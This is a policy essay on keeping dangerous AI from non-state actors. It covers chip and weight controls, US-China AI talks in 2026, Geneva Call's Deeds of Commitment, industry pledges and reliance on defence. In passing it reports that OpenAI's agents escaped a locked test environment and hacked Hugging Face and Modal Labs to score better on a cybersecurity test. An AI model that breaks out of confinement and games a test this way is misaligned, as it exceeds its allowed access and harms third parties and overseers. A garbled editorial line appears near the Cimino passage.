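Kissinger and Allison left most of the practical measures open. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest some in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their paper is best known for proposing that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. It deals separately with "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, because they are less predictable. For them it recommends nonproliferation through controls on chips, model weights and access to finished models.

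The paper proposes controlling high-end AI chips much as enriched uranium is controlled. Sellers would need a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would show whether the declared chips were still there. Officials would also check that chips reported as obsolete were out of use. Unlike uranium, chips can report where they are. A chip can estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known points, and its built-in software could then shut it down if it were in the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but not to end it.

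A hacker or a disgruntled employee could also copy a model's weights, its trained parameters. To stop well-resourced terrorists and insiders, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend giving access only to staff who need it, vetting employees more thoroughly, and having intelligence agencies share what they know about hackers' methods. They argue that keeping out a rival superpower's spies could take years and would drive away foreign researchers, since Chinese nationals make up at least 10% of the researchers at most American AI companies. They worry more about public release, which is irreversible, and propose an international agreement against publishing the weights of models as capable as expert virologists.

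Even if a model's weights are secure, terrorists could try to use it as ordinary customers. Companies can train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check a customer's identity before unlocking sensitive capabilities. A virologist with a legitimate need would then get more help than an anonymous account. Some systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get around their safeguards, though somebody eventually succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose that governments test the safeguards, and that the law presume a developer partly responsible if someone uses its model to cause serious harm.

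### What the nuclear precedents support

The first attempt to control nuclear technology failed. As Kissinger and Allison recount, Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, proposed after the Second World War that the United States share its monopoly on the bomb with the Soviet Union and Britain. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, turned this into a plan for a United Nations authority that would own all atomic weapons. The United States would hand over its bombs and share its secrets, and no country could make weapons-grade material. In 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch took the plan to the United Nations, where the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected it outright. The Soviet Union had its own bomb three years later.

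Kissinger and Allison conclude that leading states will not place themselves under a global authority, and expect similar proposals for AI to fail. The Baruch Plan's timing probably also contributed to its failure. The plan would have required the Soviet Union to forgo a weapon it did not yet have, when the United States already knew how to build one. By the time the two superpowers backed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, both had large arsenals, so they gave up very little by banning newcomers.

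That treaty has worked fairly well. Kissinger and Allison count 186 countries that have promised not to develop nuclear arsenals and only nine that have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. But in return, the treaty promises members without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology and commits the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. American protection did not satisfy every ally either, since Britain and France built their own bombs.

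The United States and China could be in a position like that of the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946, when Moscow opposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, or in 1968, when both signed the Nonproliferation Treaty. Which comparison fits depends on how Washington and Beijing see the gap between them in AI. If both expect to stay near the front, they can agree to keep dangerous models from others. If China believes that Washington wants to keep it in second place, it will see an American nonproliferation proposal much as Moscow saw Baruch's.

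### Shoulder-fired missiles and copied files

Armed groups have never had nuclear weapons, so the nuclear treaties are little evidence of whether governments can recover a weapon that has already spread. Shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles are better evidence, because one person can carry one and shoot down an airliner with it. In the 1980s the CIA gave Afghan insurgents between 2,000 and 2,500 Stinger missiles to use against Soviet aircraft, according to the journalist Steve Coll's *Ghost Wars* (2004). It later tried to buy them back, but about 600 were still missing in 1996.

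In 2002 terrorists fired two missiles at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa, Kenya, and missed. The United States then expanded its efforts to help other countries secure and destroy surplus missiles. The State Department reported in 2011 that these efforts had destroyed more than 32,500 missiles in over 30 countries since 2003. The Libyan government fell that same year. American officials estimated that it had acquired about 20,000 such missiles over the years, but by early 2012 search teams had secured only about 5,000 missiles and components.

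The campaign probably prevented some attacks, and it shows that governments can reduce the supply of a weapon even after it has spread. But missiles are much easier to control than software, because soldiers can count them, their batteries run down, and a destroyed missile is gone for good.

A laboratory that loses one copy of a model's weights has lost control of the model, because the thief can make as many copies as they like, whereas a government that loses 2 percent of its missiles still controls the rest. The danger also grows with the number of laboratories. Suppose five laboratories each have a dangerous model, and each has an independent 2 percent chance per year of losing its weights. The chance that at least one model escapes is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent, in the first year and about 26 percent over three years. If one laboratory is much more careless than the rest, better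 security at the other four makes little difference.

Chips are the part of AI most like uranium, because they are physical, scarce and hard to make. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. Chip controls can therefore hold back new developers, but they do much less to stop someone who has obtained a finished model.

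A hospital can use an AI model over the internet while the developer keeps the weights, watches for misuse and cuts off customers who break the rules. Governments could not have shared nuclear weapons on those terms. Companies lose this advantage once anyone publishes the weights of a similarly capable model, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies.

### Restrictions and talks in 2026

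American and Chinese officials had already held one round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, write that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. Later that year Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Formal contact on AI risks then stopped for two years, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

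Anthropic, a private company, imposed the first important restriction of 2026. On 7 April it announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model to the public. Instead it set up Project Glasswing to help selected organisations protect their systems against the attacks that Mythos had made possible. By July the project had 150 members in 15 countries, but none was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point in the effort to restart talks between the two governments.

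After Donald Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a protocol to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". This is close to what Kissinger and Allison had recommended. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but the official Chinese announcement gave no details of its scope. The evidence that the two countries intend to keep models from non-state actors therefore comes from Bessent.

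On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the US government ordered it to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use, so American customers lost it too. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. An order against foreign access is a crude way to stop misuse, because it treats an allied country's hospital the same as a hostile hacking group. The identity checks that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would better distinguish legitimate users from malicious ones.

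The two governments first held the new dialogue in September, as part of wider trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry confirming the meeting. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and this time the two governments' accounts largely matched. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It called AI "super intelligence", or SI, the term Trump prefers. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency, announced the same two measures, and neither text mentioned non-state actors.

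Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the U.S.-China channel or what each side would tell the other. In November, Bessent said it would let either country promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. A warning that hackers had stolen a model's weights would be useful for nonproliferation, but neither government has said that theft would count as a serious incident.

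Both governments had also announced another round of the dialogue for November, but it is unclear whether it took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described it as still to come. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, but neither the Chinese report of that meeting nor the coverage of Bessent's interview the next day mentions a separate round. The Shenzhen meeting may itself have been the November round, since The Korea Times had suggested in September that the promised "exchange" meant the leaders' meeting.

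In that interview, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version, in which a human must be involved before either side launches a "major military operation". A general who ordered an offensive would satisfy the narrower version even if drones then chose all the targets. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no military agreement, only that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is firmer evidence of a common position, because the leaders of both countries affirmed it.

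Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding covers how the two countries' own armed forces use AI. The dialogue and the incident channel are confidence-building measures. The steps that kept models from anyone in 2026 were Anthropic's decision on Mythos and the American export order, and neither was part of an agreement with China.

### Whether the two powers should bargain

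MacCarthy and Schonander think the dialogue should stay well short of arms control. They want technical experts to compare ways to test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and ways to reduce those risks. Neither government would accept restrictions in exchange for restrictions on the other. Their model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. In their view, the two governments negotiated when and how to announce it, but each had its own reasons for keeping humans in control.

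Other analysts want more ambitious agreements between the United States and China. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who favours some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo thinks the two governments could define red lines, including on the use of AI by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that red lines might come eventually, but only after smaller steps have restored a minimum of trust.

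Acting separately works better for nonproliferation than for most arms control, because a country that protects its own models reduces the danger to itself. But if an American company withholds a model and a Chinese company publishes an equivalent some months later, the American company has gained only those months. Eventually, one government will have to ask the other for restraint. It still makes sense to begin with technical exchange, because the two sides could hardly ban the release of dangerous models without agreeing on how to test for danger. However, this takes time, and Kissinger and Allison thought AI was advancing too quickly for lengthy negotiations.

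Asking China to help control the technology also conflicts with trying to keep it from China. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those rented in overseas data centres. Bessent described America's technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China will track its chips as carefully as uranium, but their own example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that sends chips illegally to China. Beijing has little reason to support a tracking system that would help Washington enforce controls against it.

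The Cold War suggests that this conflict need not prevent all cooperation. Western governments restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union for decades, yet Washington and Moscow backed the same nonproliferation treaty. McGuire wants tighter export controls on China and says these controls would not rule out cooperation on AI safety. As a compromise, each government could track the chips on its own territory and tell the other only when a large number went missing.

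### China's reliance on open-weight models

Almost all Chinese models are open-weight. MacCarthy and Schonander explain that Chinese companies release them this way to get them widely adopted at home and abroad. They argue that Beijing would see American pressure to stop as an attempt to hold back its industry, using safety as a pretext. The pressure would also be hypocritical, since the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages American companies to release open models. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai likewise warns against treating AI security as a reason to restrict civilian AI and open models in general.

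Restrictions can also hurt defenders. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models blocked his team when it tried to use them to defend itself. The team used an open Chinese model instead (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

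The best reply is to make the restriction narrow. An agreement not to publish models with the skills of an expert virologist would still allow nearly all open-weight models. China would have its own reasons to sign, since anyone could use such a model against China too. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing lists the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors among the most pressing risks the two countries share.

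A similar line would be harder to draw for hacking, because defenders need to find the same flaws that attackers exploit. Anthropic dealt with this by giving selected defenders access to Mythos first, but those left out may reasonably ask why an American company decides who gets to defend their networks.

### What excluded countries might do

Governments outside the arrangement may see it as a cartel. Pakistan told the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg describes the organization as a way to share AI with the developing world so that a few American companies do not dominate it. China's government seems to want both a special relationship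 with Washington and the support of the countries that such a relationship might exclude. When a reporter asked whether the new dialogue was a change of policy, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer, because they do not propose to keep AI from most governments and they advise superpowers against trying to be the only state with capable AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is also a precedent for offering excluded countries something in return. For AI, that could mean reliable access to the best models through monitored services, while developers keep the weights.

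The June export order makes this offer harder to believe, because the US government cut off foreign users only three days after Fable's release. A country that planned to run its hospitals or tax offices on American models would want a guarantee against sudden withdrawal, and probably some say in the rules. Without these, it might use Chinese open-weight models or train its own, as Britain and France built their own nuclear weapons.

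New developers would also make nonproliferation harder. If each laboratory with dangerous models had a 2 percent annual risk of losing control of its model weights, going from five such laboratories to ten would raise the chance of at least one loss within three years from about 26 to about 45 percent.

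## The case for binding armed groups and companies directly

Treaties between governments and controls on who gets advanced AI rely on states to restrain armed groups and companies. Another approach is to ask the groups and companies themselves to accept limits on the capabilities they hold. Humanitarian organisations have done this with rebel commanders for decades, and some AI company leaders now want binding rules for their industry.

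The argument for binding armed groups directly is that governments don't control these groups' weapons. A government that signs a treaty can order its own army to comply, but not the rebels it is fighting. It can try to defeat them or cut off their supplies, which may take decades. Until then, the rebels' commanders will keep their drones within the treaty's limits only if they want to.

The case for binding companies directly is that governments can regulate them but often do so too late. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that frontier laboratories can alter global security faster than governments and international organisations can design regulations. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a locked test environment and broke into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity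 test. OpenAI had decided how securely to confine the agents long before any treaty could have set requirements. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training its models.

### The law that already applies to armed groups

Common Article 3, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, covers wars inside a country and binds "each Party to the conflict", including rebels. Each side must care for the wounded and treat humanely anyone who is not fighting, including enemies who have surrendered. The article forbids murder, torture, hostage-taking and sentences without a proper trial. Customary law, which develops from what states consistently do because they think the law requires it, adds rules on how to fight, such as the ban on attacking civilians.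 Safeguarding Health in Conflict's *Engaging Armed Non-State Actors in Protecting Health in Conflict* (2018) explains that the protection of hospitals and health workers is part of customary law and so binds armed groups too.

An armed group that deliberately flies a drone into a working hospital breaks the law, whether a person or a program steered it. But Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions does not restrict any particular weapon. Lawyers often explain that it binds rebels because their government accepted it on behalf of everyone in the country, but this reasoning is unlikely to persuade people who are trying to overthrow that government. Some commanders also do not know the rules at all.

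No one routinely checks whether armed groups comply, either. Bongard and Somer (2011), in *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms*, found that treaties rarely include ways to monitor armed groups, and that the few they do include are weak. Both worked for Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation that tries to fill this gap.

Common Article 3 encourages the two sides in a civil war to adopt more of the Geneva Conventions by special agreement. But governments are often reluctant to sign anything with rebels, so Geneva Call asks armed groups for promises they can make alone.

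### How the Deed of Commitment works

A Deed of Commitment is a standard written pledge to respect particular humanitarian rules. As Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?* explains, an armed group's political and military leaders sign it, and Geneva Call countersigns as a witness. The government of the Canton of Geneva also signs and keeps a copy, without taking on any legal obligation. In law, the Deed is a unilateral declaration, so it does not depend on the enemy making the same promise. By contrast, several governments joined the Geneva Protocol on poison gas on the condition that everyone else complied.

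A group usually signs only after long contact with Geneva Call, and it has to accept the whole text without changes. Its chain of command must also be clear enough for orders to reach every level, and Geneva Call's staff must have direct and unimpeded access to the territory the group controls. If a group cannot meet both conditions, Geneva Call keeps talking to it but does not let it sign.

The group then agrees on a plan that sets a deadline for each measure, such as issuing an order or training its fighters, and a timetable for progress reports. For example, when the Central Division, a Syrian armed group, signed, it agreed to tighten its internal policies and give its officers and combatants more training. According to an account on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, Geneva Call planned to monitor the group through its own team and partners in the field.

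If someone reports a violation, Geneva Call checks the claim through several channels and raises it confidentially with the group's leaders. If the claim is true, it presses them to remedy the violation. In the most serious cases it could break off the dialogue, publish the violations or repudiate the Deed, but it says it has never reached that point. Signatories to the Deed on health care acknowledge that Geneva Call may publicise their compliance or non-compliance.

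An armed group that signs one of Geneva Call's Deeds of Commitment gets training, a say in how it will carry out rules that only states could write, and evidence to show civilians and foreign governments that it is more than a gang. It gets no money or legal status. The evidence matters most to a group that hopes to govern or to negotiate a peace. By January 2019, Geneva Call had worked with over 120 armed groups and de facto authorities, and more than 60 of them had signed at least one Deed. The signatures show that many groups were willing to make these promises, but not whether they kept them.

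The two conditions for signing match two of the things that made a government's signature valuable, namely command over the fighters and something for outsiders to inspect. They also exclude many of the non-state actors who worry AI analysts most. A criminal network, a hacking crew or a few dozen people with a workshop full of drones has no territory for inspectors to visit and usually no wish to look respectable.

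### A possible Deed for drones

Geneva Call's five Deeds of Commitment cover anti-personnel mines, the protection of children, sexual violence, health care, and starvation. None is about drones or autonomous weapons, though some apply to them indirectly. For example, a group that has promised to spare hospitals breaks that promise if its drone hits one, regardless of how the target was selected.

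The Deed on mines is the nearest model for a new deed on drones that select human targets by themselves. The two weapons have a good deal in common, since a mine explodes when someone steps on it, without anyone deciding to kill that person. A total ban on such drones would be clear, and clear bans have tended to last longer than conditional rules. It would also complement the draft governments have been discussing at the United Nations, which would impose duties on armed groups without asking for their consent.

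Checking this Deed would be much harder. Geneva Call can watch a group dig up and destroy its mines, but it would have as much trouble as any treaty inspector telling which drones were autonomous. Fighters may also value autonomous drones more than mines. A promise about effects, such as never using drones near hospitals or markets, would be easier to monitor because witnesses can report what happened. Geneva Call could add such a promise to its existing work before anyone agrees what counts as autonomous.

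### Whether signing makes armed groups respectable

Many governments object that arrangements like these treat rebels or terrorists as legitimate partners. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). It upheld a law that made it a crime to train designated terrorist organisations, even in using international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Court reasoned partly that such help could lend the organisations legitimacy.

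Geneva Call answers that signing a Deed does not confer recognition on an armed group. The Deed on health care repeats the principle in Common Article 3 that accepting humanitarian duties does not change a group's legal status. The APCLS, an armed group in the Democratic Republic of Congo, signed the Deed on protecting children in 2016 after two years of contact with Geneva Call's office in Goma, according to a case published by the ICRC. When the group later made another commitment, the announcement stated that signing gave it no political or legal recognition.

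This answers the legal objection better than the political one, which is that signing gives armed groups prestige. They sign in Geneva's City Hall, in the room where governments adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864, and a photograph of the ceremony is useful propaganda. But the prestige also gives groups a reason to sign, and a group that values it could lose it if Geneva Call reports a violation. Governments confer at least as much status on the same groups when they negotiate ceasefires and prisoner exchanges with them. The objection is strongest for groups that want the ceremony but don't intend to change their conduct, and Geneva Call's demand for access should deter some of them.

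A Deed in which an armed group gives up one kind of drone could also look like permission to use the rest, so Geneva Call would have to make clear that it was not approving the group's other weapons.

### Voluntary rules for companies

Companies that build military AI have no equivalent of the Deed yet. The closest project is a set of voluntary principles and practical guidelines that the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is developing with the UN human rights office. UNIDIR (2026) launched the project at that year's summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The institute reasons that companies make many of the decisions, from the choice of data to maintenance after delivery, that determine whether a weapon is reliable and whom it might harm.

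Microsoft, Hitachi America, the Japan Defense Technology Foundation and others that prefer to stay anonymous are contributing to UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, which specifies that contributing implies no endorsement and no binding commitment. A rebel commander who signs a Deed accepts more than these contributors do, because the commander promises particular measures by particular dates and lets outsiders in to check. The framework may have more effect through customers, since UNIDIR also wants it to show governments what responsible procurement looks like, and a defence ministry could make the guidelines binding by writing them into its contracts.

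Shaw and colleagues want companies involved even earlier. They point out that a laboratory's decision about whether and how to release a model can directly affect the danger from weapons of mass destruction. According to Arms Control Today's summary of their initiative, governments, AI firms and security experts must jointly shape the technology "before today's choices become tomorrow's constraints". Governments wrote the early bans on blinding lasers and seabed weapons by themselves, but anticipatory arms control also includes the designers, because some of their decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, are very hard to reverse. It is also easier to build a location check into a chip than to add one to millions of chips already sold.

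In the United States, the companies' main promise so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

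### Employees and executives who want binding rules

Some of the pressure for stricter limits comes from inside the AI companies. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the hacking incident, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Amodei signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whose signature was among the 1,324 that Willison (2026) counted a few days later.

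The signatories wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They turned to the government because a laboratory that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival. Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma because each company might prefer that all of them slow down, yet none wants to go first.

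Amodei had long hoped that competition could improve companies' behavior. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread because researchers and customers prefer companies that follow them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices. This may work for measures that cost little. But Amodei does not think companies can be left to regulate themselves, because a single company that ignored good practices could endanger everyone.

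The essay, published on 30 November, therefore proposes legislation for all frontier developers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what it would require:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and they would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
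3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access".
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. One method is a waiting period before a much stronger model may help develop the next.
5. A further rule would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

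The last two are close to arms control in the ordinary sense, since rivals would all accept a limit on what they develop. The evaluators' role would resemble that of the INF Treaty's resident inspectors. Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. An American law would not bind Chinese laboratories, so he would combine it with tighter controls on chips and better protection of model weights. His plan would therefore depend on the policy of denial that already complicates cooperation with Beijing.

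Anthropic has begun to apply some of this to itself. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. It has also put off training its next model from November to January to improve its security. But BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei himself recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, finds 14 days almost laughable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of models might follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, compared with roughly 12 to 18 months if each wait lasted 60 to 90 days.

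The gap is a fair measure of what one company will do while its competitors are free to carry on, and it supports Amodei's case for a law. It is uncertain whether Congress will pass one. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January are more supportive of regulation, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

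### Regulatory capture

Companies that help write the rules may write them to suit themselves. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) examines this danger in the UN and REAIM talks on military AI. Governments in these talks want companies' technical knowledge but insist that decisions remain "the sole prerogative of states". The paper argues that formal control over a decision does not make it independent. A diplomat who relies on a company to explain what is technically possible may adopt the company's view without noticing.

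A dispute over an AI safety bill drafted by Anthropic shows how this can happen in domestic politics. In October 2026, Politico published a leaked copy of the bill, which the company had been circulating to members of Congress. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argued that Anthropic's bill might even make it legally harder than before to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later.

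Anthropic Cimino's name is kept as in the source: Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put into legislative language ideas the company had advocated for months. He said it did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, and that some of Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that even an opening offer can become the template for a law. Anthropic agreed to revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Six weeks later, Amodei proposed that the government be able to block releases and training runs.

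The criticism may or may not have changed Amodei's proposals, but critics could respond to the draft only because somebody leaked it. Anthropic had shared it with a few congressional offices. A simple precaution would be to require companies to publish any legislative or treaty text they give to officials.

SIPRI's main remedy is for states to deal with industry from a position of "informed authority", which means setting the terms on which companies take part and being able to judge their advice. For that, states need their own experts, or at least experts whom the companies do not pay. States will have an early chance to take this approach in Geneva in 2027 and 2028, when they hold structured dialogues on what they want from rules on military AI.

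Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing expertise if they are independent. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, proposes that no frontier AI company should own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams, Kara and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising the alarm.

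OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, the company decides whom to admit and what to show them. Amodei proposes licensed testers with a legal right of entry, which would put them in a much stronger position.

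Geneva Call avoids most of this problem with armed groups because it writes the Deeds itself and does not let signatories change them. Signatories negotiate only how and when they will carry out their promises. Governments could treat AI companies in much the same way, taking their advice on whether a test is feasible or how long it needs, but leaving the choice of limits to people who do not profit from it.

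## The case for relying on defence and deterrence

Treaties, export controls and pledges are meant to stop someone from holding or using a dangerous capability. When that capability is software, one leaked copy can defeat them. If copies will eventually spread, governments should put more effort into making attacks fail, limiting the damage and recovering quickly. Supporters of this approach also rely on deterrence, which means discouraging attacks. In the best-known proposal for AI, rival powers threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects.

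### Why control may not last

The nuclear security specialist Erin Dumbacher (2025) groups AI with the internet and automation as an information technology in *The Path of Most Resistance*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House research centre. Dumbacher explains that arms control has a poor record with such technologies, which give inspectors little to see or count. For cyberwarfare, governments have agreed only to confidence-building measures and non-binding limits, and no international agreement restricts automation.

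*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, is a collection of papers that Perry World House also commissioned, with the research organisation RAND. In it, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so intertwined, and often so alike, that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets to check either. Arms control is easier for nuclear technology, which has a narrow range of uses and needs facilities that outsiders can observe.

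Vaynman and Volpe still see a role for cooperation between governments. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Their objection is weaker against rules on large training runs, which need big data centres whatever the model is for.

Even that exception fades with time, because matching an existing model keeps getting cheaper. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, concludes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that chip controls can limit who reaches the frontier but cannot long contain a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone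 with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner calls the gap between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She supports limited restrictions that lengthen it, such as temporarily keeping new frontier models private, and also supports tests that give early warning of dangerous skills. But she thinks governments should use the time to prepare, because they cannot extend it indefinitely.

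In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers should reject nonproliferation and build resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm. In their view, restriction can make things worse. If a few companies supply every model, a flaw in one model can expose every product built on it, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A government that relies on restriction will also be poorly prepared when somebody leaks a model's weights. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling who develops AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

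The buffer may now be short. In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap between the frontier and publicly available models at a few months at most. Whether that is long enough depends on the defence. If the gap is six months and good forecasting adds another six, defenders have twelve months. That is enough to repair most flaws in a widely used program, but probably not to replace the old control computers in every water plant or to develop a new class of antiviral drugs. Toner concedes that if AI advances very quickly, adaptation may not prevent a catastrophe.

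### Preparing for cyber attacks, disease and drones

To defend against cyber attacks, Toner suggests teaching the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure what to expect, getting the best models into defensive software before attackers have equivalents, and planning for recovery. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, small businesses and government offices that cannot afford their own. They also want outside experts paid to find flaws beyond those in technology companies' products.

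Narayanan and Kapoor base their optimism on the history of automated tools that search programs for flaws. These tools have outperformed people for years and are free to download, yet they became mainly a defensive technology because defenders could run them on their own systems with better access than an attacker has. They admit that the early internet was less secure, when 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines.

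Hendrycks and colleagues think the attacker has the advantage where it matters most, in critical infrastructure. These systems can go unpatched for years, because they have to run without interruption or because the company that wrote their software no longer exists, and an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw. This is a strong objection to relying on defence, but it is also a reason to spend money on securing those systems now, since chip controls will not fix them.

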